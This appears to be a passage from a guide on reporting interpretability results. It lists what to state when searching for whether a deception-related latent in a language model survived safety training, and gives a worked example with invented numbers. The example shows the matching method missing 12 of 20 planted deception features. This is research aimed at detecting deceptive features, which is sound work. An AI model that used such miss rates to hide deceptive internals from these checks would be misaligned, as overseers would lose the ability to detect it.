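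- what counted as a match, the threshold, the layers searched and the number of candidates
- the assumed chance of survival before the search, the reasons for it, and the result under a higher and a lower value
- the missed-match rate on an unchanged model, after a harmless update, and for planted features that went through the same training, with the number of features behind each rate
- the chance of a false link, and what reviewers decided about any links they checked
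- the number of links in any chain, or the number of features in any batch and the highest survival rate that the result allows
- the results of other tests, and how often all of them missed the same planted feature
- whether the conclusion changes under a stricter or looser threshold

For latent 4,012, with invented numbers, the result might read as follows:

We found no successor to the deception latent among 65,536 candidates. The same matching procedure missed 10% of features after a harmless update, and 12 of 20 planted deception features that had survived the same safety training. We estimate that it falsely links 5% of removed features to a successor. If the feature had a 50% chance of having survived before we searched, finding no successor lowers that chance to 39% (27–46%, allowing for the small number of planted features). If the chance was 80% before the search, it falls to 72%.
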